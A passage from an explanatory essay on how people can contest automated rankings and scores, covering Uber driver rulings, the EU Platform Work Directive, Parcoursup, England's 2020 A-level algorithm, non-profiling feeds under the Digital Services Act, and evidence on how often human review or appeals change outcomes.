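A driver who learns that he lost a ride because of a low score can't get that ride back, but he can use the information to contest the score, which may affect every ride he is offered in future. Getting that information was slow, and in October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers an adequate explanation and held that it owed €584,000 in penalties. Those rulings concerned the explanation and did not establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

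The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives drivers and couriers clearer rights. Only a person, not software, may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of these and certain other decisions, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer compensation. This last rule addresses the problem of the filled post, but it doesn't cover ordinary job applicants. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no record yet of how well these reviews work.

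### Parcoursup: the criteria for a university place

Students in France apply for most university courses through a national platform called Parcoursup. Each course ranks its own applicants, and many use software to produce a first ranking from grades and other data, with weights the course chooses.

The student union UNEF wanted to see these local methods. In February 2019 a court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to disclose its methods. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed the order in June. It held that only applicants had a legal right to this information, and that they could ask about the criteria and the reasons for the decision on their own application.

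In April 2020 the Constitutional Council ruled that universities must publish a report after each admissions round, setting out the criteria they used and, where relevant, how far they relied on algorithms. It did not require them to publish the software itself.

These rulings changed what the public can learn but did not change any applicant's placement. An applicant who reads the report after the round ends may find a criterion she considers unfair, but by then the course is full. The report is more useful to the next year's applicants and to organisations such as UNEF, which can challenge a criterion on behalf of all applicants.

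Parcoursup tells applicants on a waiting list their position and how far down the list the course went the previous year. The employer never told the applicant in 41st place as much. She would also have a better chance on Parcoursup, because the list moves up when other students decline offers. Students left without an offer can ask a regional commission to find them a place on another course, which doesn't displace anyone ranked above them.

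Political pressure can change placements much faster than a lawsuit. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government restored the teachers' grades where they were higher. It also lifted its limit on university places, because many more students now qualified than the universities had planned for.

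### Refusing to be ranked

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, such as a chronological feed on a social network. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this choice easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop the apps from switching people back to the feed based on profiling. Meta said it would appeal.

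The right under Article 38 belongs to the reader of the list, so a seller whose product is in 41st place can't use it to leave the ranking. A feed without profiling may still rank posts, for instance by overall popularity.

Job applicants have fewer ways to refuse automated scoring. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but it doesn't require employers to provide one. The GDPR's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision has exceptions for contracts and consent, and when one applies, the person has only the safeguards in Article 22(3). Kistler alleges in her complaint that she could not opt out without making her application less competitive. An employer that agrees to read one of 200 applications without the software still has to compare it with the 199 that the software scored.

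### How often review changes the outcome

A common objection to human review is that reviewers merely confirm the model's output. There is good evidence that this happens when staff approve outputs as a matter of routine. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the group but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights organisation. In Spain, the Eticas Foundation found that police officers kept the risk level that software assigned to victims of domestic violence in about 95% of cases.

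A low rate of changes could result from careless reviewers or from a very accurate model. High accuracy seems unlikely for the Polish system, which relied on a short questionnaire to sort people with very different problems. An operator could test the reviewers by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

Reviews made on request can change most of the decisions they cover. In 2023, private insurers in the US Medicare programme refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed, according to the health research organisation KFF. The figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

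Two differences probably explain much of this gap. People tend to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal often includes new evidence, such as a previously missing medical record. The Polish staff mostly worked from the same questionnaire as the software, and nobody had told them which results to doubt. The objection is therefore convincing against routine approval but much weaker against an appeal with new information.

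None of these figures comes from a ranking. A reviewer of a ranking also needs something to compare the application with. The employer could give a recruiter the applications ranked 39th to 42nd, in random order and without scores or positions, and ask which ones deserve an interview. This would take perhaps half an hour, and the recruiter couldn't just confirm the ranking because she wouldn't know what it was.

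### What lawsuits and appeals can't show

Court cases and appeals show that particular problems can happen, but not how common errors are. People can't object to a ranking unless they know that software ranked them, and many don't know. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* (2026) reports that experts see this as a possible reason for the small number of lawsuits over hiring tools. The 15,000 people in the Workday age group received a notice and chose to join, so their number is not a count of errors.

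A high success rate on appeal leaves the overall error rate almost unknown. Of every 100 refusals in the Medicare figures, people appealed about 12 and won about 10. Nobody reviewed the other 88. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 10%, if all 88 were right, to 98%, if all 88 were wrong.

Estimating the error rate requires checking the records of people who have not complained. The US Federal Trade Commission did this for credit reports in a study published in 2012, helping 1,001 consumers review their reports and dispute anything that looked wrong. About a quarter found at least one error that might affect their credit score, 13% had a score change after a correction, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

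A similar study of match scores could pick applicants at random, show them the data behind their scores and correct any errors. The researchers would then have to rerank each list with everyone's corrections.
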